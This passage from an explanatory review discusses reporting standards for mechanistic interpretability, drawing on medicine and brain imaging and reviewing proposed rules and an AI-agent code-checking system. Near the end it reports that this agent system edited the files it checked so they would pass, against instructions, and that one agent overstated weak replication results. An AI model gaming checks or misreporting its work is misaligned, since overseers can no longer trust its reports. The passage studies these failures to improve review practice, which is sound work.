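The wording of a published trial can also mislead. In 2010 Isabelle Boutron and colleagues examined 72 trials that had found no significant effect on their main outcome. In 58% of the abstracts, the conclusions contained "spin", wording that makes a treatment seem beneficial anyway. Spin was only slightly less common in the conclusions of the full papers, at 50%. Joshi and colleagues found a similar pattern in interpretability, where abstracts were no more overstated than the rest of the paper.

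Medicine addresses these problems mainly through trial registration and a reporting checklist. Since 2005, leading journals have required researchers to register a trial publicly before they enrol patients. The CONSORT checklist, which dates from 1996, sets out what a report of a randomised trial should contain. The 2025 version has 30 items and a new section on open science, which covers topics such as data sharing and access to the trial's protocol.

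CONSORT calls for an effect size and its precision for every main outcome. For yes-or-no outcomes, it recommends reporting both absolute and relative effects. If a drug reduces the risk of a stroke from 2% to 1%, the relative reduction is 50% but the absolute reduction is one percentage point. A circuit's recovery percentage is easy to misread because it is also a relative figure, and the raw scores are the corresponding absolute figures.

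Public registration may have greatly reduced how often trials report a benefit. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin studied major heart-disease trials funded by one US institute. Of 30 trials published before 2000, when the US public registry opened, 17 found a significant benefit. Of 25 published later, only two did. Researchers who have publicly named their main outcome can't easily replace it with one that shows a better result, but better standard treatments could also have made new drugs look less effective.

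The evidence on CONSORT is more modest and concerns earlier versions of the checklist. A 2012 review by Lucy Turner and colleagues covered evaluations of more than 16,000 trials. One checklist item covers how researchers hid the next patient's treatment from the staff enrolling patients. This was adequately described for 45% of trials in journals that endorsed CONSORT and 22% in other journals. Endorsing journals did better on 25 of the 27 items, but only five of the differences were statistically significant. The differences may also reflect more careful journals being more likely to endorse a checklist.

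Five leading medical journals endorsed the CONSORT reporting rules but did not fully enforce them. Ben Goldacre and colleagues compared the outcomes reported for 67 trials in these journals with those the researchers had registered or set out in their protocols. In 58 of the trials, the discrepancies were serious enough for the group to send a correction letter. On average, researchers added about five outcomes per trial without declaring that they were new. The journals published only 23 of the 58 letters.

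These rules apply to clinical trials. Much of the laboratory research behind new treatments has separate problems. The New York Times reports that fewer than half of 50 cancer experiments on animals and cells held up when researchers repeated them.

### False positives in brain scans

Functional MRI estimates activity in thousands of small cubes of brain called voxels. In 2009, Craig Bennett and colleagues scanned a dead salmon and tested 8,064 voxels at a threshold of p < 0.001. About eight voxels should have passed by chance, and 16 passed. None passed after standard corrections for the number of tests.

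Correcting for multiple tests became a basic expectation, but a paper could meet it and report its method accurately even though the correction failed. In 2016, Anders Eklund and colleagues tested common software on scans of people at rest, where no task effect existed. Some widely used methods for finding clusters of active voxels gave false positives up to 70% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

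In 2009, Edward Vul and colleagues found that many researchers searched the brain for voxels whose activity correlated with a measure such as a personality score, then reported the average correlation in those same voxels. More than half of the researchers who answered the group's survey had done this. With 16 people and a threshold of p < 0.001, every voxel that passes has a correlation of at least 0.74 in absolute value, even if the true correlation is zero. Researchers can avoid this bias by using one part of the data to choose the voxels and another to measure the correlation.

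Different analysis choices could also lead to different findings. In a study published in 2020, Rotem Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues gave 70 teams the same scans and nine hypotheses to test. No two teams used the same procedure, and on average about a fifth of the teams disagreed with the majority about a hypothesis. Detailed guidelines for describing an analysis already existed. Following them makes such disagreements easier to trace, but doesn't show which of two fully described procedures is right.

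Small samples were a further weakness. In 2022 Scott Marek and colleagues used scans from about 50,000 people to study how differences between brains relate to differences in abilities and mental health. The correlations were so weak that reliable results needed thousands of participants, while the typical brain imaging study had 25. This finding applies to comparisons between people, and experiments that compare the same person's brain activity under two conditions often need far fewer participants.

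### How networks differ from people

Running the same prompt through the same network twice produces the same activity, apart from tiny rounding differences. Anyone with the model and the code should therefore be able to reproduce a published score almost exactly, and a failure would suggest an error or an undisclosed setting. But reproducing the score would be weaker evidence than a replication in psychology, which normally uses new participants. The closest equivalent for a network is testing the finding on new prompts, another training run or a different model.

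Researchers can easily run a network on many prompts, so random error in an average is rarely a serious problem. Suppose ablating a head changes the logit difference by 0.01 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.3 between prompts. With 10,000 prompts, the standard error is 0.003 and the result is highly significant (p ≈ 0.001), although the effect is too small to matter for most purposes. Researchers therefore learn less from significance tests on networks than from tests on small groups of people, and effect sizes are more important.

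Running 10,000 prompts through GPT-2 small still samples only one network. The results can be precise for that network and those kinds of prompt, but they don't show how much the answer varies between training runs. Testing one person 10,000 times in a psychology study would leave the same gap. Training many large models is expensive, so small samples of models remain a problem for general claims.

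Researchers can also test every component, which no brain scanner allows. This makes them less likely to miss something, but it also lets them pick the largest of thousands of results. If a researcher estimates the effect of every connection in GPT-2 small from a few prompts and reports the ten largest, those ten will probably look stronger than they are. Measuring them again on new prompts removes most of this exaggeration and takes very little effort, so researchers have less excuse for skipping that step than they would in brain imaging.

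The choice of metric, prompts and replacement activity matters at least as much as analysts' choices do in the older sciences. The score for Wang and colleagues' circuit rose from 87% to almost 150% when other researchers ablated connections instead of heads, and using more prompts would not have removed that difference. In Mahale's multiverse study, most pairs of settings led to different descriptions of a circuit. That rate isn't directly comparable with the 74% agreement in the reanalysis project, because peers reviewed the psychologists' analyses, while Mahale included settings that produced very poor circuits.

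The explanation may be the hardest thing to choose. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that correcting for multiple tests solved the salmon problem, but that interpretability has a deeper problem because the same measurements can fit several explanations. Tyner and colleagues similarly say that an effect in psychology can replicate even if researchers have misinterpreted it. In interpretability, researchers replicated the waves in modular addition, but this did not settle the dispute over the algorithm.

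Some neuroscience tests for choosing between explanations are easy to adapt. *The Neuroscience Lens*, an online guide, recommends double dissociation. In a brain, this means finding, for example, one injury that impairs speech but not memory and another that impairs memory but not speech. For circuits, researchers would separately ablate the indirect object circuit and a circuit for another task, testing both tasks each time. If both ablations harmed both tasks equally, the supposed circuits might be general-purpose parts that many tasks need.

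The guide says neuroscience's checklist applies to networks "without modification", but it also says brain injury and ablation differ in an important way, because injured brains cannot adapt, whereas an ablated network has no opportunity to. Neither claim is quite right, since patients often recover some abilities after a stroke and networks show self-repair within a single run.

### Which rules carry over

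| Rule | Usefulness for interpretability |
|---|---|
| Report effect sizes and intervals | High, if authors say whether an interval covers prompts, training runs or models |
| Disclose every measure, exclusion and setting | High, because published code can record most of them |
| Select and measure on separate data | High, because new prompts are cheap |
| State constraints on generality | High, because many papers study a single model |
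| Run a multiverse analysis | High for small models, though someone must still decide which settings are reasonable |
| Correct for multiple tests | Moderate, because it addresses chance findings but not competing explanations |
| Set a minimum sample size | Low for prompts, higher for training runs and models |
| Preregister the analysis | Low for quick experiments on public models, higher for new or expensive ones |
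| Use registered reports | Best for replications and tests of a specific prediction |

Preregistration is a poor fit for much of mechanistic interpretability because the data already exist. Anyone can download GPT-2 small, try an experiment in a few minutes and write the plan afterwards. Simmons and colleagues recognised this problem in 2018 for psychologists who analyse existing datasets, and advised them to disclose everything and show that their results hold across many equally valid analyses. The same advice suits most work on public models. A preregistered prediction is more convincing when it concerns a model that nobody has trained or released yet.

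Registered reports would be awkward for exploratory work, where researchers often don't know in advance what they are looking for. They make more sense once someone has proposed a specific mechanism. A journal could agree in advance to publish a test of whether a circuit found in one model appears in five others, whatever the result, which would give researchers a reason to report when it doesn't appear.

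Medicine's experience suggests that adopting a checklist is much easier than getting authors to follow it. Interpretability has an advantage here because a reviewer with the code and an open model can often rerun a circuit experiment in an afternoon, change the ablation and see whether the reported percentage changes, whereas a medical journal can't repeat a drug trial before publishing it. Outside reviewers would still have to trust the paper's description of experiments on a company's private model.

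## Reporting rules proposed for interpretability research

Several groups proposed reporting rules for interpretability research in 2026, but no conference enforces a standard written for the field. Some of the proposed rules would change how authors word their claims, and others would require authors to repeat an analysis and report how much the result varies.

### Rules about wording

Lin and Liu would require five disclosures from any paper that makes a causal claim:

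1. State in the abstract whether the claim is about causes or only about association.
2. Name the strategy that supports a causal claim, such as activation patching.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the evidence for each.
4. For each core assumption, test it, show how the results change if it fails, or state what finding would count against it.
5. Discuss how the conclusions would change if the assumptions are wrong.

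The fourth rule is stricter than the paper's own abstract, which calls for stressing only one assumption.

Lin and Liu apply the rules to the indirect object circuit and list three assumptions: that the circuit contains every pathway the model uses for the task, that patching does not switch on parallel circuits, and that the logit difference captures the behaviour. Wang and colleagues had already published evidence against the first assumption, because their circuit failed the hardest completeness tests. These rules would have required them to report that failure next to the causal claim.

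Joshi and colleagues propose a shorter, seven-line form. Authors write down what they measured, the level of evidence their method provides and the level their claim needs. If the claim needs more than the method provides, they add an experiment or choose a weaker verb. They then list the explanations they have not ruled out, the settings they varied to test robustness, and the limits of the claim. The example for the last line is a result that covers English subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small but not other languages, larger models or different tasks.

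The levels are harder to assign than they look on the form. Activation patching counts as intervention and interchange interventions count as counterfactual evidence, although both copy activity from one run into another. The guidance on "encodes" is also inconsistent, so two careful researchers could fill in the form differently for the same experiment. The form's lines on alternatives, robustness and scope do not depend on the levels and are probably its most useful part.

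### Rules about stability

Méloux and colleagues propose that researchers rediscover a circuit on at least 100 bootstrap samples of the prompts, then report the average Jaccard index between the resulting circuits and how much the circuits' error rate varies. They tentatively suggest calling the result stable if the average index is above 0.8 and adding a caveat if it is not. They also recommend justifying every setting and varying the strength of the intervention. In GPT-2 small, for example, the overlap between circuits varied most when the noise added to the prompts had an amplitude of about 0.2.

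Two circuits of equal size with an index of 0.8 share about 89% of their connections. This is a demanding standard, and the researchers' own circuits fell short of it on average.

A single threshold is also stricter for small circuits than for large ones. If two circuits have ten connections each and differ in one, they share nine of eleven distinct connections, for an index of 0.82, which passes. With eight connections each and one difference, the index is 7/9, or 0.78, which fails. A "circuit" that contains the whole network always scores 1. A fair threshold would have to depend on the circuit's size.

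Mahale sets a threshold for the statement that authors derive from a circuit. The proposal is for evidence that companies file with regulators, and it has five steps:

1. List every analysis setting that a competent analyst could defend, with a citation for each.
2. Publish a fixed program that turns a circuit into a statement.
3. Run all the combinations and calculate the share that produces the most common statement, as well as the flip rate.
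4. Accept the statement only if that share is high enough.
5. Report how many combinations each setting caused to be discarded, and break down any pooled figures.

If α is the tolerated share of disagreement, the rule in step 4 is:

share of the most common statement ≥ 1 − α

Mahale considered tolerances of 5%, 10% and 20%, so even at the loosest, the share would have to reach at least 80%. On the indirect object task it was 41.1%. For the vaguest statement tested, which had only two possible versions, it was 72.9%, still below the threshold.

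A regulator could apply this rule without deciding which analysis is correct, which is an advantage. But the company chooses the list of settings, and a shorter list makes agreement easier. A company could also pass with a statement too vague to be wrong, such as "the behaviour involves attention heads". A regulator would therefore need to approve the settings and the program before seeing the results.

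The four proposals cover different parts of a claim:

| Proposal | Strength of wording | Size of the effect | Variation between analyses | Models and prompts covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and Liu | Yes | No | Only as a test of assumptions | No |
| Joshi and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Méloux and colleagues | No | The circuit's error rate | Yes | No |
| Mahale | No | No | Yes | No |

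None of the four proposals requires the raw scores behind a percentage or a comparison with a random baseline, so an author could follow all of them and still report "87%" without what readers need to interpret it.

### Public reviewing and broader frameworks

Lan and colleagues think it is too early to settle on a list of rules and propose a way to develop one. Researchers would post replications, negative results and small corrections on a shared public platform, where others could comment at any time. Much of this material is now scattered across forum threads, chat servers and private messages. Anyone could create a page for a proposed guideline and debate it there, linking to experiments. Contributors would build public profiles, so that checking other people's work could help their careers.

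The platform would also record which assumptions and experiments each claim depends on. If a later result undermined one of them, everyone following the claim would get a warning. A reader who looked up the 87% figure for the indirect object circuit could have found the later tests of other ablations alongside it. As a precedent, Lan and colleagues cite biologists' minimum reporting standard for microarrays, which measure the activity of many genes at once. They acknowledge that their platform depends on active users it does not yet have.

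Two other proposals concern the order of the research. Bugaud, in *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, proposes that researchers preregister a prediction and test it on models they have not examined, then intervene at several strengths, report effect sizes, and test the claim outside the original data. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, draw on neuroscience to separate five questions: whether heads, features or something else is the right thing to study, whether the model uses the information found there, what each part does, how the parts depend on one another, and what stays the same in other conditions. Researchers who can answer only the first two could then state that limit in their reports.

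The most detailed criteria are on Mechanistic Validity, a website that names no author and no accompanying paper. Its framework grades claims on five kinds of validity and treats each claim as only as strong as the weakest of them. Some of the advice is sensible, such as writing "a circuit" rather than "the circuit" and naming the procedure that found it. The figures are less dependable. The site's *Case Study* of the indirect object circuit reports in one place that the circuit alone recovers 87% of the logit difference and in another that ablating the circuit removes 87%, although those are different experiments. It also says that removing one Name Mover head lowers the logit difference by about 1.2, whereas Wang and colleagues found that removing all three lowered it by only 5%, or about 0.2. The criteria can serve as reminders, but the numbers are better taken from the original papers.

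### What conferences require

Conferences have general rules that overlap with some of these proposals. The 2025 checklist for NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, required authors to state whether the claims in their abstract and introduction matched the paper's contributions and scope. They also had to state whether they reported error bars or other suitable information about statistical significance, and what variation the error bars captured. They could answer "no" if they explained why.

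Papers at ICML, another large conference, include an impact statement, mainly about consequences for society. Workshops tend to ask for less. For example, the 2026 workshop call for papers on the ACL's website encourages authors to report effect sizes and random baselines but does not require it.

The NeurIPS questions are broad enough to apply to any kind of machine learning, so interpretability papers can satisfy them easily. An author can add an error bar for variation between prompts and answer "yes", even if the result would change far more with a different ablation. Lin and Liu want conferences to add the disclosures they propose to existing checklists, which would be simpler than creating a separate review.

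### Checking compliance by running the code

Reviewers can see whether a paper has a section on assumptions, but they rarely have time to find out whether the code produces the reported numbers. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, built a system of AI agents to do this. It works through a checklist of yes-or-no questions in three stages:

- **Coherence:** Agents compare the plan, code, results and conclusions. They check that effects are clearly larger than the baseline or normal variation, and that the main results have error bars or statistical tests.
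- **Reproducibility:** One agent runs the code and another repeats the experiment without seeing the original report. A further agent compares the two sets of results.
- **Generalisability:** An agent tries the finding on a new model, new data or a related task.

The researchers tested the system on 30 pieces of interpretability research. AI agents produced 20 of them, half by replicating known results and half by investigating open questions, and people wrote the other ten. The system's judgments matched those of human judges using the same checklist more than 80% of the time in each stage. Agreement fell to about 45% on average when the system could not run the code or could read only the report.

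The system found 67 (77%) of the 87 problems that the judges found, plus 51 that they had missed. In one attempt to replicate the indirect object circuit, an AI agent concluded that its results "strongly supported" the hypothesis, although its circuit retained −4.2% of the model's performance. In another project, the code calculated a correlation from only the first 20 examples, and this was not disclosed. The correlation was 0.66 in the original and 0.72 when the system used all the examples.

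These results show that running the code uncovers errors that reading misses. They are weaker evidence of how well the system would review ordinary papers, because people did only ten of the projects, and AI agents may make cruder mistakes that are easier to catch.

Three of the paper's authors judged the projects, with only one judge per project. Nobody knows how many of the 51 extra problems a second judge would have found, or how often two judges would have agreed. Raw agreement can also be high by chance. For example, two judges who each passed 80% of items at random would agree on 68% of them. The system ran three times and failed an item if any run failed it, which probably increased the number of extra problems.

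In early tests, the system sometimes edited the files it was checking so that they would pass, despite instructions not to. After Bai and colleagues restricted its access to files and tracked every change, it still occasionally altered code it was supposed to copy exactly. It also missed 20 problems that people found, including a figure that was presented as an average across several tasks but came from only one.

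People took an average of 2.2 hours per project. The system usually needed less than 30 minutes for the AI-produced projects and about an hour for the others. At that speed, a conference could check every paper with public code and have people review the failures. Treating a pass as proof of quality would be unwise, and Bai and colleagues don't recommend it.

### One claim rewritten

*The Mechanistic Interpretability Lens* gives a typical example of an interpretability claim: "the model computes indirect object identification through a circuit of 26 heads". A version that follows the main rules might read as follows, with letters for results that the authors would have to add:

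> We make the interventional claim that 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small preserve most of the model's preference for the correct name over the repeated one. We found these heads by path patching. To test them, we kept their outputs at selected token positions, replaced all other head outputs with averages for the same sentence template, and left the feed-forward layers intact. On prompts from 15 templates, the mean logit difference was 3.56 for the full model and 3.10 for the circuit, which is 87% of the full model's value (95% interval: A; random circuits of equal size: B). Ablating connections instead of heads raises this figure to almost 150%. Across 100 bootstrap samples of the prompts, the circuits we found had a mean Jaccard index of C. We assume that the averages do not activate unused pathways and that the logit difference captures the behaviour. Activity outside its normal range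 would be evidence against the first assumption, and a large KL divergence would be evidence against the second. If either assumption is wrong, 87% may misstate what the heads normally contribute. The circuit is incomplete, since removing the same heads from it and from the full model can leave their mean logit differences 3.09 apart. Other circuits may work equally well. The claim covers only this model and these templates.

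The new version has 204 words, compared with 12 in the original, and would fill most of an abstract. Mahale's criterion would make it longer, but it applies only to evidence filed with a regulator.

Most of the extra length is information that Wang and colleagues or later researchers had already published elsewhere. Only the interval, the random baseline and the bootstrap would be new work. Authors could put the full version in a box in the main text and use a shorter one in the abstract: "On template-generated prompts, 26 attention heads preserve 87% of GPT-2 small's logit difference when we replace every other head's output with its average." This 23-word version includes the model, the prompts, the measure and the ablation, and no longer implies that the 26 heads are the whole explanation.

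### Objections to the rules

**Standards could keep poor methods in use.** In 2023 a sensible committee might have required researchers to score feature descriptions on unseen text, but features from random networks later turned out to pass that test. Lan and colleagues respond that guidelines should set only minimum requirements and stay open to revision, like a Wikipedia page. Hu and colleagues likewise prefer to apply their principles repeatedly as evidence comes in, and warn against a "static checklist".

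The objection is much stronger against rules that impose a metric or threshold than against rules that require disclosure, because raw scores, prompts and ablation settings remain useful after researchers change their preferred metric. The 0.8 threshold is among the most vulnerable of the proposed rules, though Méloux and colleagues present it as a suggestion for discussion.

Authors can treat a checklist as a formality. Lin and Liu accept that authors might paste in standard paragraphs, and want reviewers to learn to tell real assumptions from perfunctory ones. But this relies on the same busy reviewers who would have let the standard paragraphs through. In psychology, authors often cited the easiest disclosure rule and ignored the rest.

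A better safeguard is to ask for results that someone else can recalculate. "We tested robustness" is easy to write, but a reviewer with the code can check a Jaccard index. Some important judgements, such as whether a metric captures the behaviour, will still depend on an expert reading the paper.

One objection to reporting rules is that exploratory research needs freedom. Joshi and colleagues say that their checklist should not discourage such research, and that a narrow claim with clear limits is more valuable than a broad one without them. Lin and Liu's rules exempt papers that avoid causal language. Neither reply addresses how much computation stability tests require. Repeating a fast search 100 times is manageable for GPT-2 small but could take a lot of computation for a large model. Méloux and colleagues themselves calculated exact effects only in GPT-2 small because of the computation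 required.

The requirements could instead depend on the claim. In a short note labelled as exploratory, authors might only need to name the model and prompts and explain how they chose their examples. Authors who claim to have found how a model performs a task would have to run the full set of tests.

**Usefulness may be a better test than careful wording.** In 2025 Neel Nanda and colleagues proposed "pragmatic interpretability", in which researchers judge a method by its performance on a measurable task chosen to stand in for a larger goal, such as safety. A forum essay, *the endgame for mechanistic interpretability*, contrasts this with Leo Gao's more ambitious aim of finding circuits that are necessary and sufficient for a behaviour. Gao's side expects deeper understanding to carry over better when models change. The essay traces the dispute to the field's lack of an agreed goal.

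The pragmatic approach avoids some wording problems. A researcher who reports that a probe detects deception better than the alternatives doesn't need to claim that the model "represents" deception in a particular layer. The approach also exposes weak methods quickly, since a high reconstruction score doesn't compensate for a tool that fails at the intended task.

Success on one task does not guarantee success on another. Joshi and colleagues point out that probes built on sparse autoencoders have failed when the data changed. They argue that a test task justifies a broader conclusion only if it rules out explanations that would pass the test but fail at the real goal. Lan and colleagues add that researchers still have to define what it means for a method such as steering to "work".

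Effect size and scope matter at least as much for a practical tool as for a scientific explanation. For example, a monitor might catch 99% of harmful conversations and wrongly flag 1% of harmless ones. If one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, the monitor will raise about 100 false alarms for each harmful conversation. A company wouldn't have to establish what the monitor's features represent, but it would still have to report both error rates, the conversations and models it tested, and how well a simpler monitor does on the same conversations.
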